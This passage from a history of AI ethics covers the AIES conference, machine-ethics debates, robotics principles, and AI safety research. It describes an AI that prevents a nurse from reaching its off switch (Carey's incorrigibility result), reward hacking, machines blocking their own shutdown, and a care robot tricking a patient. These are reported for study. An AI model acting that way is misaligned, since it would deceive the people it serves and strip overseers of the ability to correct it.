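The long-term side had substantial funding. The founding grants of the Cambridge and Berkeley centres totalled about $21 million, close to the $23 million that the Initiative spent. But the Cambridge grant was spread over ten years and also covered short-term questions. The two centres together had about $2.6 million per year, while the Initiative spent about $4.7 million per year.

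### After the first grants

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's grants ended in 2022, and nobody has replaced it with a joint fund under the same name. Its grant portal lists no open calls.

Access Now, a digital rights group that the Initiative had also funded, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020. It wrote in an open letter that it had not found that the partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". The founders had intended companies and other organisations to be equally represented, but Access Now complained that the companies did not systematically consult civil society or respond to it.

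The Cambridge centre moved further into ethics teaching in 2021, when the university launched a master's degree in AI Ethics and Society that the centre's staff developed and teach. The evaluators date the launch of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI to the same year, which was too late for it to shape the 2015–2019 wave. The Leverhulme Trust's ten years of funding, counted from the announcement, ended in December 2025.

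## What place did the AI, Ethics, and Society conference give each tradition?

Conference papers are better evidence of what researchers worked on than guidelines or mandates. The main general meeting in these years was the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) launched in 2018. It grew out of three one-day workshops where machine ethics and superintelligence were both well represented. The conference organisers also kept a place for both traditions, but by the second year papers on fairness, explanation and privacy outnumbered papers from the two traditions by two to one.

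### Three workshops

AAAI hosted the first workshop in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015, less than three weeks after the Puerto Rico meeting. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, edited the papers, according to dblp's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2015). A speaker who presented work on verifiably ethical robots wrote in a University of Liverpool blog post, *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), that some participants wanted to know how society could deploy AI ethically, while others, including the speaker, wanted to know how to make an AI behave ethically. A Japanese researcher who met the Andersons at the workshop wrote in *Morality here and there* (2015) that they had discussed the state of machine ethics and testing moral algorithms on people from different cultures.

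Superintelligence was most prominent at the second workshop, held in Phoenix in February 2016. The organisers invited papers on "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity" and on ways to ensure moral behaviour in AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016). Of the 13 scheduled papers, at least five were about machines far more capable than today's. Walsh argued that the technological singularity, runaway growth in machine intelligence, may never happen. Roman Yampolskiy classified the ways in which AI could become dangerous, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares tried to state instrumental convergence mathematically. None of the 13 titles mentioned fairness, bias or privacy.

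Jessica Taylor's paper on "quantilizers" shows how technical this work had become. A maximiser picks whichever plan scores highest. A quantilizer ranks the plans that an ordinary nurse might follow, keeps the best-scoring tenth, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often a nurse would choose it. Suppose one nurse in 10,000 would crush the pills into the patient's soup. A maximiser that scores plans by doses given could choose that plan every time. The quantilizer chooses it at most once in 1,000, because keeping only a tenth of the plans raises any one plan's probability at most tenfold. The protection depends on how good the list of ordinary behaviour is, and a quantilizer will also miss some excellent plans that no nurse would think of.

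In the afternoon, about a dozen people with grants from the Future of Life Institute gave short talks. Richard Mallah, one of the organisers, arranged this half of the programme (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016, *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*). Fallenstein spoke on aligning superintelligence with human interests, and Conitzer on building ethics into AI. Because the institute's grants had brought both traditions to the workshop, it is a poor measure of how many researchers had come to the subject on their own.

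Walsh chaired the third workshop, in San Francisco in February 2017. According to the schedule in *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017), the Andersons were to present a new version of their principle-based approach a couple of hours after a talk on an AI's off switch by Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. The closing panel, "Value Alignment: what and how?", included Conitzer, Russell, Walsh and Matthias Scheutz, who studies robots that follow norms. They could all discuss value alignment, even though Russell mainly meant keeping machines within human control and Scheutz was closer to machine ethics.

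### The conference and its calls for papers

ACM's special interest group on AI announced the conference on 20 September 2017 in *New Conference* (2017). Conitzer and Rossi, two of the 2015 grant winners, sat on its steering committee with Sven Koenig, who had co-edited the 2016 workshop papers. For the first conference, held in New Orleans in February 2018, the organisers appointed a programme chair for each of four fields: Rossi for AI, Huw Price of the Leverhulme Centre for philosophy, Gary Marchant for law and Jason Furman for jobs. The event sold out, with over 300 people registered, according to *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

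Some of the conference's funding came from the long-term side. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists six sponsors, including the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that aims to improve civilisation's long-term prospects of survival. Both also sponsored the 2019 conference in Honolulu, but by then it had ten sponsors, including Google, Facebook, Amazon and the National Science Foundation.

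The organisers' lists of welcome topics show how the subject widened. The lists come from two AIES calls, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* for the 2018 conference and *Call for Papers* (2018) for the 2019 conference.

| Event | Machine ethics | Long-term risk and value alignment | Fairness, transparency and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 workshop | Mechanisms to ensure moral behaviour | AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity | None |
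| 2017 workshop | Architectures for ensuring ethical behaviour | Value alignment in autonomous systems; measuring progress in AI | None |
| 2018 conference | Moral machine decision making | Value alignment; human-level AI; controlling AI | Fairness and transparency; trust and explanations |
| 2019 conference | Moral machine decision making | Value alignment and AI safety; human-level AI; meaningful human control of AI | Fairness and transparency; trust and explanations; surveillance and manipulation |

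The conference therefore explicitly invited work from both traditions every year, which few guidelines did. The organisers added fairness, law and "AI for social good" without dropping either tradition, but their wording on long-term topics became milder. "Threat to humanity" appeared for only one year, and the organisers replaced "controlling AI" with "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats and campaigners used about autonomous weapons.

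The first conference opened with a public panel subtitled "Discussing the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The organisers' description of the panel mentioned value alignment, bias, the handling of data, regulation and lost jobs. The panellists were Wallach, Furman, the philosopher Paula Boddington and the computer scientist Peter Stone. No researcher who had argued for taking superintelligence seriously, such as Bostrom or Russell, took part.

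### What researchers submitted

The organisers accepted 61 of 162 submissions for 2018, according to *Proceedings of the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2019), and 69 papers for 2019. Sorting all 130 by title, from AIES's *Accepted Papers* (2018) and the next year's *Accepted Papers*, gives this tally:

| Subject | 2018 | 2019 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | 14 (23%) | 11 (16%) | 25 (19%) |
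| Long-term risk and value alignment | 3 (5%) | 3 (4%) | 6 (5%) |
| Fairness, transparency and privacy | 17 (28%) | 28 (41%) | 45 (35%) |
| Other | 27 (44%) | 27 (39%) | 54 (42%) |
| Total | 61 | 69 | 130 |

The rule was to put each paper in one row only:

- **Machine ethics** takes titles about machines that make moral decisions, or that learn or follow moral or social norms.
- **Long-term risk and value alignment** takes titles that name alignment, resistance to correction, or a race to develop AI.
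- **Fairness, transparency and privacy** takes titles about bias, discrimination, diversity, explanation or privacy.
- **Other** takes everything else, including law, jobs, weapons and the moral status of machines, since a being whose interests count need not make moral decisions.

This method is weak because it relies on one reading of each title, with no second coder. A title can't show what a paper argues, and some titles fit two rows. A paper on adapting a kidney exchange "to align with human values" is under machine ethics because the algorithm decides which patients get priority, but it could just as easily count as value alignment. Adding it to the long-term row, along with papers on AI strategy, AI accidents and inferring people's goals from their behaviour, would raise that row from six papers to ten, or 8% of the total. Six may also be too many, because value alignment doesn't have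 to be about the long term, and one of the six papers is about the rights of service robots.

These doubts don't change the main results. Machine ethics had about four times as many papers as the long-term row, or at least twice as many after those changes. Fairness, transparency and privacy gained 11 papers in a year. The fall in machine ethics from 14 papers to 11 is too small to mean much, since reclassifying a few borderline titles would erase it. Both calls for papers included "human-level AI", but no accepted title contains that phrase or the terms "superintelligence" or "AGI".

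The count also depends slightly on the source of the list. dblp's *AIES 2018* (2018) lists only 57 full papers and one-page abstracts in the published proceedings. Two of the four it leaves out are on machine ethics, including an attempt to formalise Kant's principle that people must never treat others merely as means. Counting only the proceedings would give 12 machine ethics papers out of 57.

The few long-term papers were prominent, with five of the six given as talks, compared with about half of the machine ethics papers. Two of the three long-term papers in 2019 were by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and Gillian Hadfield of Toronto, the first with a third author. Gillian Hadfield was one of that year's programme chairs, although reviewers did not see authors' names. So few people wrote on the subject that it could easily have disappeared from the programme in a given year.

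Counting papers by the organisers' session titles would give a different result. The 2018 session called "Machine Ethics" had four papers, but only John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim's, which tried to base machine ethics on something other than people's intuitions, was about how a machine should decide. The others were about the rights of service robots, the moral status of machines and trust in medical AI. Three of the four papers under "value alignment" were about machines that follow norms or ethical principles, and the fourth, by Ryan Carey, was about machines that resist correction. So by 2018 machine ethicists were presenting their work under a label that came from AI safety research.

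AIES's *Program Guide* (2019) lists papers from both traditions under session headings such as "Norms and Explanations", "Artificial Agency" and "Social Science Models". No session was called "machine ethics" or "superintelligence".

### Machine ethics at the conference

Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT gave the first invited talk at the 2018 conference, on the Moral Machine website. By then it had gathered 40 million decisions from 3 million people in 200 countries and territories. They described clusters of countries with markedly different preferences, and linked the differences to modern institutions and deep cultural traits. They hoped the data would help people agree on global principles for machine ethics, but the differences between countries leave it unclear which answers a carmaker should follow.

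In an invited talk the next day, Patrick Lin objected to concentrating on crashes at all. He argued that self-driving cars face ethical problems in ordinary choices, such as where to position themselves within a lane. Moving away from a cyclist may mean moving closer to an oncoming lorry. He thought that giving a machine good values might help less than people expected, because many such choices are neither right nor wrong and two good values can conflict.

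Conitzer's team reported some of the work it had proposed to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. For the kidney exchange paper, Rachel Freedman and her co-authors asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary patients, used the answers to estimate how much weight each kind of patient should get, and built those weights into the program that matches donors with recipients. The team also published a paper on when people want AI to make decisions at all, the question that Danielson had accused Wallach and Allen of neglecting. Its title has no moral term, so it falls under "other" in the tally.

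In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Dieter Vanderelst and the roboticist Alan Winfield warned their own field that ethical robots could easily be made harmful. They had worked on robots that predict how their actions will affect a person and choose the action that protects her. In experiments, a small change was enough to make such a robot compete with the person or act aggressively towards her. A care robot that can work out what would harm a patient already has most of the abilities it needs to harm her. Vanderelst and Winfield still favoured ethical robots, but concluded that engineers alone could not prevent misuse and that governments would have to legislate.

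The best paper of 2019 was about learning norms. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer, of Facebook, studied software agents that learn to coordinate by practising with copies of themselves. Such agents might all learn to drive on the left and do very well in training, then fail when they join a group that drives on the right. Peysakhovich and Lerer showed that adding a few observations of the real group's behaviour to the training could lead agents to adopt that group's convention.

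This approach resembles Wallach and Allen's bottom-up design, but the agent learns only what a group does. That is enough for driving, since either side of the road is fine if everyone agrees. But a care robot that learned its conventions from a ward where nurses routinely ignored patients' refusals would ignore them too.

### Long-term risk and value alignment at the conference

The off-switch talk at the 2017 workshop was about the repair problem. The Berkeley group had worked out when a machine that is unsure what people want will let them turn it off. Suppose a care robot is considering hiding the pills in the patient's food. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that she would hate it, at −10. It has three options:

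- **Act without asking.** The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Drop the plan.** The value is 0.
- **Propose the plan and leave the off switch with a nurse who knows the patient's wishes.** The nurse allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone. In general, if *u* is the plan's unknown value, deferring is worth the average of max(*u*, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or of stopping. The result depends on the nurse judging correctly and the robot being uncertain.

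Carey challenged the second assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's model of a machine that helps a person pursue a goal only the person knows. Carey showed that programmers' mistakes can remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the programmers in the example forget to include the possibility that the patient objects, the robot is certain that hiding the pills is worth 10. If it also believes that the nurse stops one good plan in ten, deferring to her is worth only 9, so it does better by preventing her from reaching the switch. People most need an off switch when the programmers have made a mistake, so Carey wanted machines whose obedience to shutdown commands depends on fewer parts of the system being correct.

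In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared the goal a designer gives a machine to a contract. Economists have long known that no contract can cover every situation. A nurse's contract does not forbid her to crush pills into soup, but she knows not to, because law, professional custom and ordinary decency fill the gaps. A machine's goal is also incomplete, but the machine has nothing to fill the gaps with. The two researchers proposed studying how to build AI that can draw on those outside norms as people do. This comes close to machine ethics, since the machine would have to recognise which norms apply to a case that nobody wrote down. But they wanted the norms to keep the machine doing what its principal, the person it works for, would have wanted.

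*An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre, is about people's growing habit of describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage. They argued that a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and that talk of a race might help start one. They suggested presenting AI as a project on which countries could cooperate. Later that spring, the same fear led OpenAI to promise in its charter to stop competing.

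People can accept these arguments without expecting superintelligence. A government can worry about a race to build ordinary military AI, and a designer can worry about incomplete goals in a warehouse robot. Dragan's invited talk in 2019, on working out what a robot should optimise, was just as practical. She treated the task as a collaboration in which the robot learns from people's comparisons, from their pushes on its arm, and from the imperfect goals that engineers give it. Such work fitted a general conference more easily than the 2016 papers on dangerous AI had, because it kept the technical core of the older concern with less need to discuss how likely a catastrophe was.

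### The neighbouring conference

Fairness researchers had another venue, the conference that grew out of the FAT ML workshop in the same period. Neither machine ethics nor long-term risk appears in that conference's title. AIES was therefore the natural venue for these two older traditions, and one might have expected fairness researchers to publish elsewhere.

Many fairness researchers came to AIES anyway. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini won the best student paper prize for a study of what happened after researchers publicly named companies whose AI products gave biased results. AIES had far more papers on fairness than on alignment, even though fairness researchers had a second conference to choose from. This suggests that many more people were working on fairness, though alignment researchers may also have preferred to publish elsewhere, for example at the large machine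 learning conferences.

By the third conference, in February 2020, the guidelines had become a research topic too. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) discussed who had written 88 such documents and why. It opened with a list of risks that critics associate with AI, which started with algorithmic bias and ended with superintelligence, as "even the possibility of existential threats". Four years earlier, the workshop's organisers had put AI as a threat to humanity second on their list of topics.

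## How did the question move from ethical machines to responsible designers?

Machine ethicists still had a place at AIES in 2019, but by then most people in AI ethics were asking what the people who build, sell and use a machine should answer for, more than what the machine itself should decide. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), by eight machine ethicists and commentators, called the study of developers' conduct "by far the largest" branch of the field. In robotics, the change had begun several years before the wave.

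### Rules for people instead of robots

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences (EPSRC) and one for arts and humanities, held a retreat on robotics. The group included lawyers, social scientists and artists as well as engineers. They drafted five rules, put them online in 2011, and published them formally six years later (Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*). In paraphrase:

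1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should use the illusion of emotions or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
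5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The drafters began with Asimov's laws and rejected them. They wrote that a robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm, and that even people misunderstand orders. Their main objection was that Asimov addressed his laws to robots, when any law must apply to the people who design and use robots. Winfield (2011), a roboticist and one of the drafters, presented the rules on his blog as precepts for "researchers, designers, manufacturers, suppliers and maintainers". Article 9 of the Japanese guidelines instead addressed AI itself, asking it to follow its makers' code.

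The commentary on the second rule describes a case much like the Andersons' refused pill. A robot that watches a vulnerable person around the clock and sends what it records to a hospital may help her, but its designers have to balance that benefit against her privacy and her right to control her own life, for instance by refusing treatment. The Andersons had the robot do this balancing at the bedside, whereas Boden and colleagues left it to the designers and suggested an off-switch as one way to do it.

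For the fifth rule, the drafters considered a public register of robots. Britain records a keeper for every car but not for every dog or cat, and they thought cars were the better model because an injured person would then know whom to contact.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and another of the drafters, had argued for this view since 2008. She held that people will own robots and decide what they can do, so people are responsible for them and should avoid making them moral agents. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) wrote that the academics at the retreat agreed people are remarkably eager to identify with machines. She worried that companies and governments could exploit this confusion by presenting a robot as the responsible party when something goes wrong.

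Bryson's conclusion is about what people should build, so it does not depend on showing that a machine could never be a moral agent. *Robots are not just tools* (2017), a commentary on the principles, objected that the drafters assumed too easily that they knew the limits of future developments. She could accept that objection and still recommend against building machines that could be moral agents, though the recommendation works only if builders follow it.

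Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, raised the problem that if humans are responsible and robots are not, putting a robot in someone's job replaces a responsible agent with a machine that isn't one. A nurse who ignores a patient's refusal can explain herself and face discipline. If a robot ignores it, a register would identify the robot's owner, but the owner was not in the room and may not know what happened.

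### Ethics by, in and for design

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist, gave the different questions separate names in 2018:

- **Ethics by design** means building the ability to reason about ethics into the machine.
- **Ethics in design** means the engineering and regulatory methods by which people examine a system's effects on society.
- **Ethics for design** means the codes of conduct, standards and certification that keep developers and users honest.

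In the care robot example, ethics by design means that engineers program the robot to weigh a patient's refusal against the harm of a missed dose. Under ethics in design, they ask patients beforehand whether they want a robot that reports them. Under ethics for design, an inspector can refuse to certify a manufacturer that did not ask patients this question.

Ethics by design is not quite the same as machine ethics, although Revista IDEES equates them. *Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018) included methods for guaranteeing that a machine stays within given moral bounds. A fixed limit could do that without any moral reasoning, as in Moor's example of the cash machine.

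In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), four researchers at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, distinguished *ethically aligned* machines, which behave in ways people find desirable or at least acceptable, from machines capable of *ethical reasoning*, which solve ethical problems. One of their examples is a machine that estimates a patient's blood sugar from video and offers insulin above a set level. It solves a hard factual problem, but the ethical part is trivial because the designers have already written the rule. The Andersons' robot does significant ethical reasoning because it has to infer when a patient's health outweighs her autonomy.

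Cave and colleagues argued that every engineer should want aligned machines, and that machine ethicists are unusual in pursuing reasoning as a means to alignment. A robot that reasons about ethics is therefore worth building if it behaves better than one whose designers did the reasoning for it. Cave and colleagues thought there were good initial reasons to try, including the chance of improving people's own conduct, but they also wanted more research on the risks. People disagree about what counts as acceptable behaviour, and a machine with sophisticated moral reasoning might raise the question of whether it has rights and responsibilities of its own.

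### Are there good reasons to build artificial moral agents?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) put the burden of proof on machine ethicists. They rejected all the reasons machine ethicists had given for building robots that reason morally without human input, and called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have this ability. Poulsen and colleagues replied individually, often disagreeing with one another, and Formosa and Ryan wrote a joint defence, *Making Moral Machines*.

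One reason given for building moral machines was that they were inevitable, because robots entering hospitals, homes and armies would have to be moral agents. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answered that a machine can work in such a place without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's breathing and speech, while the human operator still decides what to do. They were right about this, and Winfield conceded the point, adding that the only explicitly ethical machines in existence were a handful of laboratory prototypes. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher in Pisa, defended a more modest claim. If a task takes moral judgement when a person does it, anyone who automates the whole task must either ignore the moral side or build in some way of handling it. Society could also forbid the automation, but he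 thought it naive to expect people to decide that on purely moral grounds.

The argument from harm fares little better as machine ethicists first stated it. Lifts have door sensors and lawnmowers have guards, and nobody has proposed that either should reason about right and wrong. If the aim is safety, van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote, people should call the products "safe robots", since the word "moral" invites users to believe that the robot cares about them. Formosa and Ryan replied with three kinds of case in which a safe machine is not enough:

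- The machine would allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river.
- Protecting one person means endangering another.
- Safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine.

Fossa gave a good example of the conflict with autonomy. A patient who is weak but of sound mind decides to stop eating, and her robot keeps feeding her. The robot is safe and never hurts her, but most people would still think something had gone wrong.

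These cases show that ethics involves more than safety, but not that the robot has to do the moral reasoning. Alejandro Rosas, a Colombian philosopher, thought that programmers could do that reasoning and that fixed instructions would be enough for the care robots of the time. Adam Poulsen preferred to let a robot make moral decisions within limits set by its designers. His imaginary wheelchair lets an impatient user take the controls, to respect her independence, but takes them back if she is about to hit someone.

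The disagreement then depends on whether designers can foresee the situations a robot will meet. Machine ethicists had argued that they cannot, because robots and their surroundings are too complex. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommended restricting the surroundings. For example, nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, but it only plays Go. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment" and gave the example of a dishwasher, which works safely because it washes the dishes inside a box.

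Formosa and Ryan's best reply on this point concerned self-driving cars. The cars could be restricted to roads with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, though an animal could still wander in. On all other roads, people would still face human drivers, whom Formosa and Ryan expected to be more dangerous than the cars. If they are right, the restriction may lead to more deaths. Winfield did not think complexity was a special reason to build moral machines, because every robot is somewhat unpredictable in an unpredictable world. If moral machines ever became practical, he wanted them to face tougher tests than other robots.

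Defenders of moral machines put much less weight on public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked whether the public was supposed to trust the algorithm, the designers or the process. Someone would have to open the algorithm to scrutiny, the designers would need a code of conduct, and the process would need standards and certificates. People would be responsible for all of these. Formosa and Ryan concluded that trust counted neither for nor against moral machines in general. A care robot might judge it right to trick a patient with dementia into taking her medicine, and its moral reasoning would then make it less trustworthy. Winfield thought that a patient should be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine. She might come to trust it if it then did what she expected, but he doubted that its ethics would have much to do with that trust.

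It is also unclear whether a moral machine would prevent misuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagined a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner in a car that won't start because it detects alcohol. Formosa and Ryan asked why a car that cannot even consider the violence would be better. That is a fair question, but a car that can consider it might still judge badly. Erica Neely, of Ohio Northern University, called preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" to build moral machines, since people can misuse almost any object. The other example was an elderly man who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. Neely thought the answer depended on the robot's job. A robot he had accepted to look after his health should probably refuse, and one that served as an extra pair of hands should bring the wine.

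Some machine ethicists had hoped that machines would reason better than people, without bias, fatigue or self-interest. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins objected that nobody could check this without an agreed standard of moral truth. They also feared that people who handed over their moral decisions would lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan defended a narrower claim that needs no such standard. They argued that a driver with a split second to react acts on instinct, while a computer may have time to take moral considerations into account. This is plausible, but it compares the computer only with a person who has no time to think. The Andersons, who expected machines to behave better than most humans, would not let a machine act alone in any area where there is no consensus on what is right. That seems to rule out letting a machine decide in the crashes Formosa and Ryan rely on.

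The reason for this research that holds up best is that people learn about morality by trying to program it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that people do not reason by applying ethical theories, so programming the theories won't explain human morality. But the Andersons had a program that extracted a principle from experts' judgments, and they claim nobody had stated that principle before. Winfield learned from his experiments that it was a mistake to expect a robot to resolve dilemmas better than people do. The proposed moratorium would permit such research because it applies only to commercial products. Winfield and the critics were therefore closer than their papers suggest. He considered their call to halt commercial development premature only because none had started.

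This leaves open who is to blame when a moral machine gets it wrong. The Andersons wanted the blame to fall on its human designers and builders, so on their view a machine can reason about ethics without being responsible for anything. Formosa and Ryan accepted that there may be a "responsibility gap", in which a machine makes some decisions itself and nobody is fully responsible for them. They thought regulation could close it by making manufacturers or owners legally liable, much as a dog's owner can be liable for a dog she does not fully control, or by requiring users to buy insurance. This partly answers Boddington, since an injured person would get compensation, but that person might still want to see a particular individual punished.

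### A crash choice, asked both ways

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. The researchers varied nine factors, including how many people would die, their age, sex and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. From the 40 million decisions, they estimated how much each factor affected people's choices. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The visitors were volunteers, and many were young, educated men, so their answers do not represent whole populations.

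In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry considered the same kind of crash and wrote 20 rules for automated driving. Its members put human life above animals and property, as the website's visitors did. But they prohibited any distinction by age, sex or physical condition, which conflicts with the visitors' preference for the young. They also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, though they accepted that programming cars in general to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. They held that nobody can standardise a real choice between one life and another in advance. In their view, accountability passes from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the authorities that decide on roads and law.

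Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h when two pedestrians step out 10 metres ahead. Even if it brakes at once, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs almost 14 metres to stop, so it will hit them at about 26 km/h. It could swerve, but there is a cyclist in the next lane.

A machine ethicist would ask what the car should do. The simplest moral machine that Formosa and Ryan describe counts the people in each lane and steers towards the smaller number, so it would hit the cyclist. A better program would also estimate the risks. If each of the two pedestrians has a 10% chance of dying and the cyclist a 15% chance, staying in the lane would lead to 0.2 expected deaths and swerving to 0.15, so the car still swerves. If the cyclist's risk is 25%, it stays. A car with an absolute rule against steering into someone who was not in danger would stay whatever the risks.

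Someone interested in the makers' responsibility would start earlier, with the decision to let the car drive at 50 km/h on a street where people could step out 10 metres ahead. At 30 km/h it would have stopped in 5 metres, and nobody would have needed to choose. They would also ask who approved the risk estimates, whether anyone tested them on cyclists, whether the car kept a record, and who compensates the victims.

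Asking about the makers' choices would prevent many of these crashes, but not all of them. Formosa and Ryan point out that safer cars will still face some of these choices, though fewer. When a car does face one, its software will do something, even if it only brakes in a straight line, and someone will have chosen that response beforehand. Rosas thought that the law should settle these cases and that the car should just comply, with no moral reasoning. The makers then made the car's "decision" months earlier and can answer for it. The two approaches differ only when a machine has to work out an answer from general principles in a case that its makers never considered.

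### The question returns with language models

The companies that make language models, the systems behind chatbots, are in that position every day. One model may get questions about a refused pill, a divorce and a disputed will within a minute, and no designer could list every such question in advance. So developers have gone back to writing down the values the machine itself should act on.

The versions of OpenAI's Model Spec published in 2025 rank instructions by priority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the businesses that build on the model, then the user's. The model needs judgement to interpret them, but it should not pursue additional goals of its own, such as acting as an enforcer of law or morality. A care assistant designed this way could discuss a patient's refusal with her, but it should not e-mail her doctor unless the clinic had set it up to do so.

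Anthropic relies more on the model's own moral judgement. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it said it hoped Claude would be a good and wise agent. It generally preferred cultivating judgement to setting rules, and was more interested in practical ethical skill than in theory. It also set a few absolute prohibitions and, for the present, asked the model to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical views. Claude may openly refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for correcting it. Anthropic's reason was that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. Anthropic was thus addressing the repair problem from the superintelligence tradition while also asking for something close to Moor's explicit ethical agent.

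Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, but neither is evidence that the models do. Bryson's old worry now applies to these documents too, because a company that credits its model with moral judgement could blame that judgement when the model gives harmful advice. But the company chose the values, trained the model on them and put its name to the document, which makes that excuse harder to use.

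## What did "safety" come to mean in AI ethics principles?

Many drafters who left superintelligence out of their principles still promised that AI would be safe. Researchers had used "safe" and "robust" when discussing problems ranging from faulty code to a machine that evades shutdown. By 2019, most people who wrote or counted principles used the words more narrowly, to describe a system that works reliably and withstands attack.

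### Four ways for a system to fail

The paper attached to the 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, was by Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, who studied machine superintelligence at Oxford. They divided robustness into four parts:

- **Verification** ("Did I build the system right?"). Engineers try to prove that if the surroundings meet certain assumptions, the system's behaviour will meet certain requirements.
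- **Validity** ("Did I build the right system?"). A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. It meets its requirement, but the requirement is wrong.
- **Security**. Engineers try to stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- **Control** ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). People need some way to step in once the system is running.

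The three researchers went through the list twice, first for existing technology and then for AI that might surpass people at most mental tasks. In the short term, control covered problems such as how a self-driving car hands the wheel back to its driver. In the long term, it included Bostrom's repair problem, and the researchers called systems that would not resist shutdown or correction "corrigible." Security also changed in the long term, because people might have to build "containers" to protect themselves from the system itself.

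Russell and his co-authors argued that the chance of such systems only had to be more than negligible to matter, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. They did not claim that such systems were likely. As a reason to distrust confident dismissals, they noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

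Machine ethics has a small place in the paper. The researchers listed it under law and ethics, with the question of how a self-driving car should weigh a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. They returned to it under validity, citing Wallach and Allen's point that an ethical theory is little use in an emergency if a machine takes too long to apply it. They doubted that anyone could write down people's preferences "in the style of near-future machine ethics" for powerful systems working in many fields. They noted that nobody could yet encode a whole body of law, and that a literal version would work badly because lawmakers rely on human readers to apply the law flexibly. They thought machines that learn values might do better.

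### From superintelligence to accidents

The following year Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated part of this list for engineers who worked on present systems. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and noted that public discussions often called the effort to prevent them "AI safety". They sorted five problems by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated them with the cleaning robot that also appears in the White House report:

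- **The designers chose the wrong objective.** The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (a negative side effect), or cover a mess with something it can't see through and collect its reward (reward hacking).
- **Checking the objective is too expensive.** The robot should throw out sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, though nobody has time to answer a question about every object (scalable oversight).
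- **The robot learns badly.** It may experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) deliberately avoided centering its discussion on superintelligence. It acknowledged that public debate had concentrated on superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives, but argued that invoking such extreme cases was usually unnecessary and could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

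The restatement kept validity, since side effects and reward hacking are both cases of a system doing what its designers wrote instead of what they meant. It left out security because attacks are not accidents. It nearly dropped control as well, since Amodei and colleagues mentioned machines that block their own shutdown only in passing, under side effects, as "an interesting problem in its own right".

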